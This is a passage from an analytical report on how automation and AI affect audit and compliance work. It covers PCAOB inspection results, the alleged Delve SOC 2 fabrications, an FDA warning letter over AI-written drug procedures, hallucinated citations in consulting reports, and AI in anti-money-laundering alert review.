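Inspectors chose the same number of EY audits by each method in 2024 and 2025, so choosing fewer risky ones doesn't explain the fall in EY's deficiency rate. Among the 48 chosen for risk each year, the number with serious deficiencies fell from 17 to 3. Inspectors also examined revenue about as often, in 44 audits in 2024 and 42 in 2025, but the number with revenue deficiencies fell from 9 to 1. They may still have picked easier companies within each group or judged similar work less strictly.

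### Better methods, training and technology

The audit firms made several changes that could have improved their work. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) attributes the smaller improvement in 2024 to more in-person work, more training for junior staff, closer supervision and more central experts on audit quality. Firms had introduced many of these measures in 2023, and the update's examples don't include technology.

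EY had spent several years standardizing how its teams perform audits. According to Bloomberg Tax, EY gave difficult areas such as business acquisitions to central teams and moved more than two-thirds of its audit work ahead of the client's year end. Both changes could plausibly reduce deficiencies, since specialists see more of the hard cases and teams have less to finish close to the deadline.

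EY also dropped some of its audit clients. A firm that drops its riskiest clients may get better inspection results even if it audits the rest as before. Investors in the dropped companies benefit only if the next auditor does a better job.

EY called its 2025 result the "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI. But the investment also paid for training and higher salaries, so EY's statement doesn't show how much AI contributed. Richard Jackson, the technology chief of EY's audit business in the Americas, told CFO Dive that the investment program had included "traditional AI" since it began in 2024. EY introduced generative and agentic AI later, and Jackson said the 2025 result does not reflect them.

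The dates support this. Inspectors looked mostly at audits of 2024 accounts, which EY's teams would generally have finished by early 2025. The agents EY announced in April 2026 came too late to affect those audits. So the fall to 8% is not evidence that the agents the Big Four are now installing work, though data analytics and older machine learning may have contributed.

Other firms' results make it harder to attribute the whole improvement to expensive technology. Jha reports that, among US firms the PCAOB inspects every year, the rate fell from 52% to 18% at those outside the global networks. That drop is larger than EY's, and these firms are unlikely to have spent close to $1 billion. Over the same period, the rate rose from 24% to 26% at foreign members of the global networks, although the networks share many of their tools across countries. The comparison is rough because the groups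 audit different companies, but it suggests that shared tools were not enough to improve results.

### Whether inspectors became more lenient

The PCAOB was changing while it inspected these audits. Its chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the request of the head of the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC later replaced most of the board and cut the PCAOB's budget by nearly 10%. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) reports that in 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before Williams left and five afterwards.

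A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog makes the most detailed case for doubting the inspections. It calculates that the Big Four's rate in 2025 would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued. Improvement usually slows as a rate approaches zero, but this time it accelerated. Unlike the year before, the PCAOB also released the August reports without a staff study explaining the improvement.

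The same source also raises suspicions about the reports' dates. In 2025, the Big Four's reports all had the same date. In 2026, Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. A firm can challenge findings in a draft report before the PCAOB publishes it, and can then ask the SEC to review them. The source suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board, or perhaps the SEC, to remove findings. But these discussions are confidential, and it concedes that the theory involves "piling one speculation on top of another".

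An earlier forecast by EY weakens the theory that the new board removed many of the findings. In October 2025, EY expected inspectors to find serious deficiencies in less than 10% of its audits, according to Bloomberg Tax. The board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, didn't take office until February 2026. EY may have counted on winning some challenges, but if its forecast reflected what inspectors had already told it, the new board could have removed only a few findings. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reports that the acting chair had already described a fall in deficiencies in September 2025.

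Inspectors could still have become more lenient before the draft reports. They were working during a campaign to abolish or shrink their employer, and some may have avoided borderline findings without being told to. Comparing draft and final reports would not reveal this.

Leniency by the PCAOB doesn't easily explain the improvement. The deficiency rate of foreign network firms rose slightly, whereas leniency toward all auditors would probably have lowered it. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that the PCAOB found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, down from more than 75%, which suggests that it was still inspecting critically. Favoritism toward only the largest and most influential firms wouldn't explain why smaller US firms improved even more.

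Another possibility is that inspectors were too strict before. Audit firms have argued privately that deficiency rates rose after the pandemic partly because inspectors began citing minor errors, according to a press report reposted by CAalley. If so, part of the recent fall could be a return to the old standard. The firms have an interest in this explanation, but it can't be dismissed, because inspectors use their own judgment to decide how much evidence is enough.

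Better methods and training probably explain at least some of the improvement, because they began before the change of leadership and the rates were already falling in 2024. It is unclear how much of the faster improvement in 2025 came from more lenient inspection. In October 2026, Logothetis said that the PCAOB was still working out what had produced the results.

### Evidence that could settle the question

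The draft inspection reports would show whether anyone removed findings at a late stage. The PCAOB can't normally publish them, but audit firms may discuss them with their clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee the audit. The CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that these committees ask their auditors what changed between the draft and final reports, and why. Congress could also ask about the changes.

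The PCAOB could check for a more gradual loosening of standards by having today's inspectors review audit files from 2023 without seeing the original findings. If the earlier inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 26 of 100 files and today's found them in only 12, the difference would have to come from the inspectors, because the files would be the same.

Neither test would show whether AI helped. To find out, a firm could assign a tool at random, as suggested earlier, and the same inspectors would have to judge audits done with and without it by the same criteria. Ideally, inspectors wouldn't know which audits had used the tool. Audit teams have to document their use of AI, which makes this difficult, but someone could remove those references from copies of the files.

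Such a test would also need many audits. If a tool halved the rate of serious deficiencies from 8% to 4%, researchers would need about 550 audits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. The PCAOB reviewed only 256 Big Four audits in 2025. A firm could get a clearer answer from fewer audits by also counting smaller errors, which are more common.

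Firms could start by comparing their existing license records, which show which teams used a tool, with their internal reviews of some finished audits. This would show whether teams that used the tool had fewer deficiencies. The comparison would be imperfect because better teams may adopt tools sooner, but it would be more informative than counting users.

The PCAOB's new board plans to focus its inspections on firms' overall quality-control systems instead of deficiencies in individual audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis also wants inspectors to use firms' own risk assessments when deciding where to look. Inspecting the system makes sense when thousands of audits depend on one platform. But if the PCAOB makes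 these changes just as firms begin to rely on AI agents, it will be even harder to tell whether the agents caused a rise or fall in deficiencies.

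## Three cases in which expert checking was missing or is alleged to have been

PCAOB inspectors check the audits of listed companies, but much compliance work gets less outside scrutiny, and people may discover its faults by accident. Customers with leaked files raised the alarm about Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned during a factory visit that AI had written a drug maker's procedures. In Australia, an academic noticed errors in a Deloitte report, which cited works that don't exist.

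### Who writes what in a SOC 2 report

Suppose a payroll company promises to cut off departing employees' access to its systems within 24 hours. In a genuine SOC 2 examination, the company designs and operates this control. Software may collect the list of leavers and the times their logins stopped working. An independent accountant then decides how many leavers to check, examines the evidence and records whether the control worked.

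In the report, the company describes its systems and controls, and its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate. The accountant writes the overall opinion and describes the tests of each control and their results. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, so it takes more testing.

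US state law requires a licensed accountant to perform these examinations, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. Most companies that sell SOC 2 software can't sign the opinion themselves, and some refer customers to accounting firms that can. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains how these arrangements can threaten an accountant's independence, for example if the software company sets the fee or the deadline. An accountant who gets 80% of their clients from one software company would also find it hard to fail many of them.

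### What customers allege about Delve

Delve, a company founded in 2023, promised that AI agents would make customers compliant in days instead of months. Investors valued it at $300 million. In March 2026, an anonymous customer accused Delve of inventing evidence and writing the conclusions that independent auditors were supposed to reach (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve – Fake Compliance as a Service*).

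The accusation rests largely on a spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of customers' draft reports. DeepDelver and people at other Delve customers analyzed 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same clumsy sentence about device security in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports also contained identical tests and results. In each one, the auditor's section stated that certain controls could not be tested because the company had had no security incidents, lost no customers and made no significant changes among its key staff.

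Repeated wording proves little, because honest accountants also reuse phrases and "no security incidents" may be true of many small companies. The results on staff changes are harder to explain. If each company had a 95% chance of making no significant change during the period, the chance that all 259 made none would be about one in 590,000 (0.95²⁵⁹). Even at 99% each, the chance would be only about 7%. So at least some of these results probably did not come from examining the company concerned.

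DeepDelver's most serious allegation is that some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its business. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve's platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that Delve marked security training as complete for employees who had done none.

DeepDelver's own employer was partly at fault. It adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and it said nothing when Delve's software gave false answers to a potential client's questions. The price should also have been a warning. Delve first asked for $15,000 but settled for $6,000, including a second certification and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole fee had gone to the testing, it would have paid the specialists only $30 an hour. DeepDelver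 says the employer got an automated scan instead.

It is unclear how much AI was involved. Delve advertised AI agents that write reports and validate evidence, but DeepDelver calls the product "practically devoid of any real AI" and describes pre-filled forms and manual screenshots. If that is right, customers believed AI was doing work that nobody was doing.

### What Delve admits and what it disputes

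Delve's chief executive told customers, in an email that DeepDelver reproduces, that a document with links to draft audit reports had become public through human error. The chief executive also called the allegations false and assured customers that their reports were still valid. Both sides therefore agree that drafts leaked, but they dispute who wrote the conclusions and what the auditors did before signing.

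Delve has since said that it only provides software and that independent, licensed auditors issue all final reports. It attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*.

This could explain the repeated sentences, and even the early verdicts if the auditors treated them as placeholders, tested every control and changed the text where necessary. DeepDelver alleges that they signed without doing that work. The auditors' working papers could settle much of this, because they should contain the evidence for each test. Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the allegations are unproven.

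WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that the start-up program Y Combinator cut ties with Delve in early April 2026. In a video, the founders apologized for "inconveniences", offered free repeat audits and accused their critic of buying the product under false pretenses and taking company data. On April 21, plaintiffs in a California federal court filed a class action that names Delve. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software and treats the allegations as fact, so its account calls for some caution.

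None of these events proves that the audits were fake. A lawsuit's claims are unproven until a court rules on them. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Y Combinator acted hours after DeepDelver separately alleged that Delve had copied another start-up's code. Y Combinator's decision may therefore have had little to do with the audits.

If the allegations are true, companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves be liable, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). A start-up that showed its report to a hospital, for example, would have made a false promise about patients' data, even if it didn't know the report was flawed.

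### How the accounting profession responded

The AICPA, which sets the standards for SOC 2 examinations, has announced that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. It can act against members who broke professional standards and refer unlicensed accountants to state authorities. Its notice mentions no action against the vendor.

Accountants had noticed the problem earlier. In its *2024 Spring PR Prompts*, MNCPA, Minnesota's society of accountants, warned that some auditors seemed to think their duties shrank when a client used SOC 2 software. In February 2026, the month before DeepDelver's article, an accountant complained in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* that some firms' reports were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it."

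The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new advice the AICPA gave in May 2026 to peer reviewers, the accountants who periodically check other firms' work. Reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, so where the risk seems high, reviewers may compare about five from different partners. If a firm used identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, its work does not meet the standards.

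Comparing files makes sense because copying can't be detected from a single report. Each of Delve's 259 drafts might have looked acceptable on its own, apart from the grammar. But a language model can reword a template for every client in seconds, so future fakes might not share any sentences. Reviewers would then have to trace conclusions back to evidence, for example by asking a client's directors whether a board meeting took place.

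Pearlman notes in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new accounting firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrolls. A firm that signed 50 reports a month could issue 900 before that review, while truthfully telling customers that it was enrolled in peer review.

### The drug maker whose AI never mentioned a rule

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products sold for shingles and genital herpes. When FDA inspectors visited in October 2025, the owner told them the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each batch.

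US rules require a drug maker to have a quality unit, the staff who approve or reject such documents. According to the FDA's warning letter of April 2, 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), Purolea's unit had not properly reviewed what the AI wrote. The company had also sold its products without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The owner said they did not know the law required this, because the AI agent had never told them.

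A reviewer who checked only whether the AI-written pages were clear and consistent could have missed the absence of a legally required step. Catching it required someone who already knew the rules or would read them. The owner may never have asked the AI what the law required before a first sale. The FDA did not publish the conversation, so the case is weak evidence of how good the AI was.

If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent. This requirement is stricter than the FRC's approach to audit tools, which allows less human review after convincing tests. It covers only one company, which had already broken the rules, but the FDA based it on regulations that apply to every drug maker.

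The letter doesn't specify what a review must involve, and a review by someone who knew as little as Purolea's owner would achieve nothing. The FDA partly addressed this by advising the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. A consultant who knew the regulations would probably have asked about process validation early on.

Manufacturing Chemist reports that this is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a manufacturing violation. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the action doesn't mean the agency opposes AI. The FDA's conditions for using AI again support that reading.

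Purolea had other problems besides AI. Inspectors saw insects and filth in the building. The company had released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes and relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable. Purolea stopped making drugs, but some were still on the market, and the FDA asked how it would verify their quality.

### Deloitte's references to works that don't exist

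In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the IT system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department was paying for an independent check of whether the system followed law and policy, not for an audit of accounts.

In a letter to Australia's finance department on September 2, 2025, Deloitte explained how it had used AI. The employment department had agreed to an AI tool for analyzing the system's code, after Deloitte set out the risks and how to reduce them. Just before finishing, the team also used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte mentions the employment department's consent only for the code analysis.

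The published report cited academic works that don't exist and, according to CFO Dive, included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. On August 22, a journalist asked Deloitte about two books and two articles that the report had attributed to named scholars. The finance department admitted that it learned of the errors from the media, according to a press release from the Greens (2025), an Australian political party.

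Deloitte wrote in its September letter that its team had been trained to check AI output against sources, and that people had reviewed the output. They had corrected some errors and missed others. Six weeks later the firm's chief executive apologized to the employment department and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, October 14, 2025). These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the reviewers skipped steps that Deloitte's rules required. In either case, the firm had a policy that should have caught the errors.

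The review may have been weak because the task was formatting. People check a legal conclusion because they expect it to be difficult, but few would expect a formatting tool to invent a book. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, told CFO Dive that firms should review AI output as if an intern had prepared it. That is sensible advice about how carefully to check, but it may lead reviewers to look for the wrong errors, since an intern formatting footnotes is likely to get a page number wrong and very unlikely to make up a book by a real professor.

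Finding such errors takes little time. Checking a report with 150 references, at three minutes each, would take seven and a half hours. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the contract.

The corrected version, published on October 3, removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of an Australian Financial Review article. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* records that the department replaced the report again on February 3, 2026 to make more corrections. These corrections may not have involved AI, but they came after Deloitte told the government in September 2025 that it had completed a full review.

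Deloitte said in its updated *Statement of Assurance* (2025) that the corrections did not affect its findings. *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* says that Rudge also hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate, because other evidence supported its conclusions. The findings may well be right, but the department had paid for an independent check, and readers who find an invented court quotation have good reason to doubt the parts they can't verify.

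### More invented references in 2026

Other cases soon followed. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province in which Deloitte cited false studies under real researchers' names. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or semi-official documents.

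KPMG released a report on AI agents in October 2025. It had withdrawn the report by June 2026, after GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, checked the 45 citations and reported that some were fabricated and others mangled (Sherman, 2026, in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*). In August, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reported similar problems in several PwC publications from 2024 to 2026. In November, Accenture, a consulting firm, was accused of publishing a research paper with up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

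GPTZero gains customers from such discoveries, and AI detectors can be wrong about whether AI wrote a text. But people can establish that a cited study doesn't exist without using a detector.

The reports from KPMG, PwC and Accenture were published research, which investors do not rely on as they do an audit opinion. Audit files also go through more layers of review. These cases are therefore weak evidence about the firms' audits. They do show that a firm with thousands of professional checkers can still publish a document whose sources nobody checked properly.

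### Each cause needs a different kind of checking

If DeepDelver is right, Delve's reports already had a human in the loop, since a licensed accountant was supposed to test the evidence and sign. The problem would be that everyone involved gained from a quick pass: the customer got a document that helped it win business, Delve made a sale and the accountant collected a fee. Adding a second accountant from the same referral network would not solve this. It would help more to make the accountant's income independent of the software company and to have someone with no stake in the result occasionally examine the evidence.

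Purolea needed knowledge of FDA regulations. Its owner had asked AI for help with them, and so may have wanted to comply. A careful but untrained reviewer would have helped very little, because the main error was an omission from the documents. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to showing a need for an expert, though a second AI system given the regulations might have found the gap if someone had thought to ask it for a list of legal requirements.

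Deloitte had plenty of experts and a strong interest in protecting its reputation. The check it needed was clerical, and software could have done much of it by searching a library catalog for every reference and listing those it couldn't find. A person would then have had to look up only those. More automation might have prevented this failure more reliably than reminding staff again to be careful, although it would not have shown whether a genuine source supported the claim.

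### Which of these failures needed AI

The conduct alleged against Delve did not require AI, since anyone with a word processor can copy a conclusion into 259 documents and change the client's name. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* compares the allegations to the case of BF Borgers, an audit firm that the SEC charged over fabricated audit documentation affecting more than 1,500 filings. The PCAOB had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 BF Borgers audits it inspected. Delve's claims about AI may still have contributed by making a price and speed that should have seemed suspicious look like progress.

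Most of Purolea's violations, such as the insects in its facility, would probably have happened without AI. It is less clear whether the company would still have skipped process validation. Without AI, the owner might have copied procedures from the internet and made the same mistake, or found the task too difficult and paid a consultant. The AI-written documents may have given the company enough confidence to do without one.

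Deloitte's report would almost certainly not have contained invented references without AI. Human authors cite the wrong page, misspell names and occasionally make up a source on purpose, but they don't accidentally invent books by real academics while formatting footnotes. Review would have been hasty without AI too, but it would have let through smaller mistakes, and the same carelessness would not have become a national news story.

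### Why published failures can't give a failure rate

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often AI-assisted compliance work fails, because that also requires the total number of jobs. Twenty known cases of invented references would be 1% of 2,000 AI-assisted reports, but 0.001% of two million. No public register counts such reports, and firms don't always disclose that they used AI.

The number of failures is unknown too. Outsiders can easily expose a false reference in a public document by searching for it. SOC 2 reports and audit working papers are confidential, so similar errors in them may never become public. Outsiders could analyze Delve's drafts only because they were leaked. Public cases may therefore overstate the importance of invented references relative to other errors, such as a badly chosen test that an AI agent wrote up convincingly. Successes are even less visible because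 newspapers don't report them.

Researchers could get a better estimate by choosing 300 published consulting reports at random and looking up every reference. If 6 reports contained invented references, the rate among all the reports sampled from would be around 2%, and probably between 0.7% and 4.3%. The same method would work for confidential reports if the AICPA's peer reviewers selected some files at random, traced the conclusions to the evidence and published the totals.

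## Automated monitoring of payments and benefit claims

A bank that monitors payments for money laundering checks far more items than an audit team does, and nearly all of them are legitimate. A tool can therefore be right about 99% of payments and still be wrong about almost every payment it flags, so banks usually have people investigate a flagged payment before acting on it. Two government agencies accused people of cheating on benefits after little or no investigation, and later had to repay large sums.

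### From an alert to a report

US banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), issued against TD Bank, summarizes the rules. A bank must report transactions totaling $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that the money came from crime or that the customer is trying to avoid reporting requirements. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or is unusual for the customer, if it can find no reasonable explanation. It generally has 30 days to report after first detecting the relevant facts. The bank does not need proof to report, and the authorities decide whether to investigate.

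A café that normally deposits $3,000 in cash a week might start depositing $9,500 every few days and sending most of the money abroad. The bank's software compares payments with a set of patterns, called scenarios. One scenario is repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, the level at which a bank must report cash automatically. The café's deposits would match this scenario, so the software would create an alert.

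A first-line analyst then looks up the café's history, its owners and the people it pays, and either closes the alert or escalates it. A more experienced investigator examines the escalated case. If the café has won a contract to cater a festival and imports its coffee directly, the investigator may close the case. Otherwise the bank files a report and decides separately whether to keep the café as a customer.

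AI now does part of the work at several of these steps. Machine learning can replace the fixed scenarios or rank the alerts, and agents can do much of the first-line analyst's research. Bretton AI's *AI agents for financial crime compliance* describes agents that investigate alerts, gather evidence from several systems and draft a report for human review. The company, which sells these agents to banks, said in February 2026 that escalated cases still depended on an experienced investigator's judgment (Bretton AI (2026)).

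### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are illicit. Its tool catches 90% of the illicit payments and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That produces 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so fewer than one alert in a hundred is right. A lower false alarm rate helps a great deal:

| False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
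|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching more of the illicit payments hardly changes these shares. If the tool in the top row caught all 100, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

At the 0.1% rate, a bank that blocked every flagged payment without investigating would stop 11 innocent payments for each illicit one. Some of these would be rent or a small company's payroll. Whether this error rate is acceptable depends on how the bank responds to a flag. Asking customers to confirm a payment by text message takes them a minute, so a bank could reasonably automate it. Closing an account can stop a person from receiving wages, and EU rules will require meaningful human intervention in that decision from July 2027.

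Investigation raises the share of alerts that are true because it adds evidence the tool didn't have. Suppose first-line analysts handle the 10,089 alerts in the top row and close 99% of the false ones, but also mistakenly close 10% of the true ones. They would escalate 100 false alerts and 81 true ones, so about 45% of escalated cases would be true. That is enough to justify a closer look, but still a poor basis for closing accounts.

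At 20 minutes per alert, this first review would take nearly 3,400 hours, or about two years of one person's work, so banks have an obvious reason to give it to software. An AI agent that made as few mistakes as the analysts would produce the same 45%. But neither the agent nor the analysts would see the 10 illicit payments that the tool never flagged.

### What banks have measured

The most detailed recent figures come from OCBC, a bank in Singapore, whose own staff measured them. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning system that looks for money mules, customers whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and quickly pass them on. The system uses 280 measurements of each customer's behavior and background. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts have time to investigate about 100 of them.

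Analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts as money mules, compared with 61% under the bank's previous fixed rules. Monthly alerts also rose from 211 to 302. These figures imply about 269 confirmed mules a month, up from 129, though the new system had been running for only a month.

OCBC achieves its 89% success rate by flagging very few customers, so the rate is consistent with the invented example. If 11 of the week's 100 alerts are false and the system has scored 25,000 cases, the false alarm rate is only about 0.04%. The system also uses up to 180 days of a customer's activity, which reveals more than a single payment does.

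Because the tool flags so few customers, it misses some mules. In a test on cases from December 2025, about one in five mules scored below the threshold for an alert. The real share may well be higher, because the test covered only cases that people had reviewed. Zhang and colleagues chose this threshold partly because a lower one would have produced more alerts than the analysts could handle. The number of analysts therefore limits how many mules the bank can catch, even with a good tool.

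The analysts also protect customers. If OCBC had acted automatically on all 302 monthly alerts, it would have treated about 33 innocent people as criminals. Instead, trained analysts make the final decision after seeing each customer's score and an explanation written by a language model. The analysts said these explanations made their work easier, but in tests the language models sometimes overstated how much a factor had contributed to the score, occasionally tenfold. Automation bias may also account for some of the 89% confirmation rate, because the analysts had already seen the score and explanation when they confirmed the alerts. OCBC could check this by having other analysts judge some of the same customers without either one.

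In an older test at the Norwegian bank DNB, machine learning reduced manual reviews by 51% but detected only 80% of suspicious cases, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of research on compliance technology.

Banks have published less about AI agents. Crosman (2026) reports in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* that FNBO, a bank in Omaha, estimates its agents halve the time needed to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering. This estimate measures only speed, so it doesn't show whether the agents miss evidence.

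### How well current models handle alerts

In December 2026 Bretton AI published a test of 14 leading models on 79 first-line investigations. A model passed only if it correctly decided whether to escalate the alert and also wrote an accurate record that a bank could defend to a regulator. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of the time, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 40% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 37%, according to Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*

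The pass rate doesn't measure how much AI catches, so it doesn't support Randall's conclusion that AI catches less than half "at best". On average, the models agreed with human analysts' decisions 65% of the time, and many attempts failed only because the record was inadequate. A bank needs adequate records to show why it closed an alert, but a poor record is easier to correct than a failure to catch a criminal.

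Eight models failed to escalate suspicious cases more often than they escalated innocent ones. For 11 models, most wrong decisions were errors of judgment, in which the model often noticed the warning signs but still drew the wrong conclusion. The average pass rate fell to 13% in complex cases, where money moved between the customer and at least ten other parties. Every model failed the same 24 of the 79 cases. Those might be the hardest cases, or the human analysts might have got some of them wrong.

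Bretton has a commercial interest in the result, though it isn't obvious which result would benefit the company. Low scores could discourage banks from using AI, or persuade them to buy specialized software instead of a general model. In February, Bretton had said that AI workflows "excel" at routine first-line reviews. That claim is consistent with low scores only if its software adds a great deal to the models.

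Other research suggests that the software around a language model can improve its results considerably. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) compared ways of deciding which alerts to escalate, scoring each from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. A language model working only from the alert scored 0.41. The score rose to 0.59 when software retrieved relevant evidence for the model, and the researchers' full system reached 0.62. Fixed rules scored 0.29 because, although they caught 78% of the suspicious cases, only 18% of the cases they escalated were suspicious. A bank that wants to automate first-line review should therefore test the complete system it plans to use on its own alerts, because a model's general ranking is a poor guide to how that system will perform.

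### A bank that automated too little

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank left 92% of its US transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring system, according to the US Department of Justice. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and five bank employees helped one of them. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay $1.8 billion. FinCEN imposed its own penalty of $1.3 billion.

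According to FinCEN's consent order, when the bank installed its monitoring software in 2008, it used some of the supplier's standard scenarios without considering whether they suited its business. The system lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98% of domestic transfers through the network that carries most wages and bill payments. The officer in charge of anti-money-laundering compliance knew by 2017 that the system did not cover checks. But the bank stopped changing its scenarios while it upgraded the software, and later added no new ones while it prepared to replace the system. The bank admitted the facts set out in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.

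Employees did not make up for the missing automation. In 2020 the bank's internal lists of its largest cash customers included a supposed clothing company that moved between $8 million and $20 million a quarter, even during the pandemic. An analyst singled out the company, but the compliance officer's only comment on the report was to ask for it quarterly instead of monthly. Prosecutors later charged a man associated with the company.

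The bank couldn't keep up with the alerts it already had, and in 2018 more than 70,000 were waiting for review. The following year a senior executive called the situation "really concerning", and the bank's global head of anti-money-laundering responded partly by looking for ways to make reviews less rigorous. If the unmonitored transactions had produced alerts at the same rate as the rest, full monitoring would have created about 12 times as many (1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5). The increase would probably have been smaller because wages and household bills are rarely suspicious, but the bank would still have needed many more investigators, or software that could safely dismiss most of the false alarms.

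It did not want to pay for either, and managers listed keeping costs flat among their accomplishments in their annual self-assessments. The problem continued even after an investigator made the right decision. Between 2018 and 2021, customers received more than $5 billion through accounts that staff had already asked to close but that were still open.

The TD Bank case is strong evidence that a large bank needs automated monitoring, since nobody can investigate a payment that neither software nor a colleague has flagged. It is weaker evidence for AI, because ordinary monitoring scenarios that covered checks and domestic transfers would have closed much of the gap in coverage.

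### US guidance on checking a bank's models

US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on such software in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, supersedes guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement about money-laundering models. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

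The regulators' guidance describes it as good practice to validate a model, generally before its first use, and to monitor it afterwards. Validation includes examining the model's design and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The regulators also recommend "effective challenge" by people who understand the model, are independent enough to criticize it objectively and have enough influence to get it changed. The TD Bank analyst who noticed the clothing company apparently had no influence over what the bank did about it.

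Money laundering alerts are difficult to check against real outcomes. A bank knows whether its analysts confirmed an alert, but it may never learn whether the customer committed a crime. It knows even less about customers the model didn't flag. OCBC could reduce this uncertainty by using 10 of its 100 weekly investigations on customers who scored just below the alert threshold. If 4 of the 10 turned out to be mules, the bank would know that it needed more analysts or a lower threshold. Choosing 10 customers at random from all 25,000 would probably find no mules.

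The guidance covers machine learning that scores customers, but not generative or agentic AI, which the regulators describe as new and rapidly changing. It also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If OCBC were a US bank, the guidance would apply to its scoring model but not to the language model that explains the scores. It also would not apply to an agent that closes first-line alerts. The regulators tell banks to rely on their own risk management for such tools. KPMG (2026) reported that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

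The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. Whatever software a bank uses, it must monitor transactions and report suspicious activity, which TD Bank failed to do.

### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide that people had committed fraud and impose penalties on them. In other cases, MiDAS referred suspected fraud to staff. The state later reviewed both groups of cases, which allows a rare comparison of automated accusations with and without human involvement.

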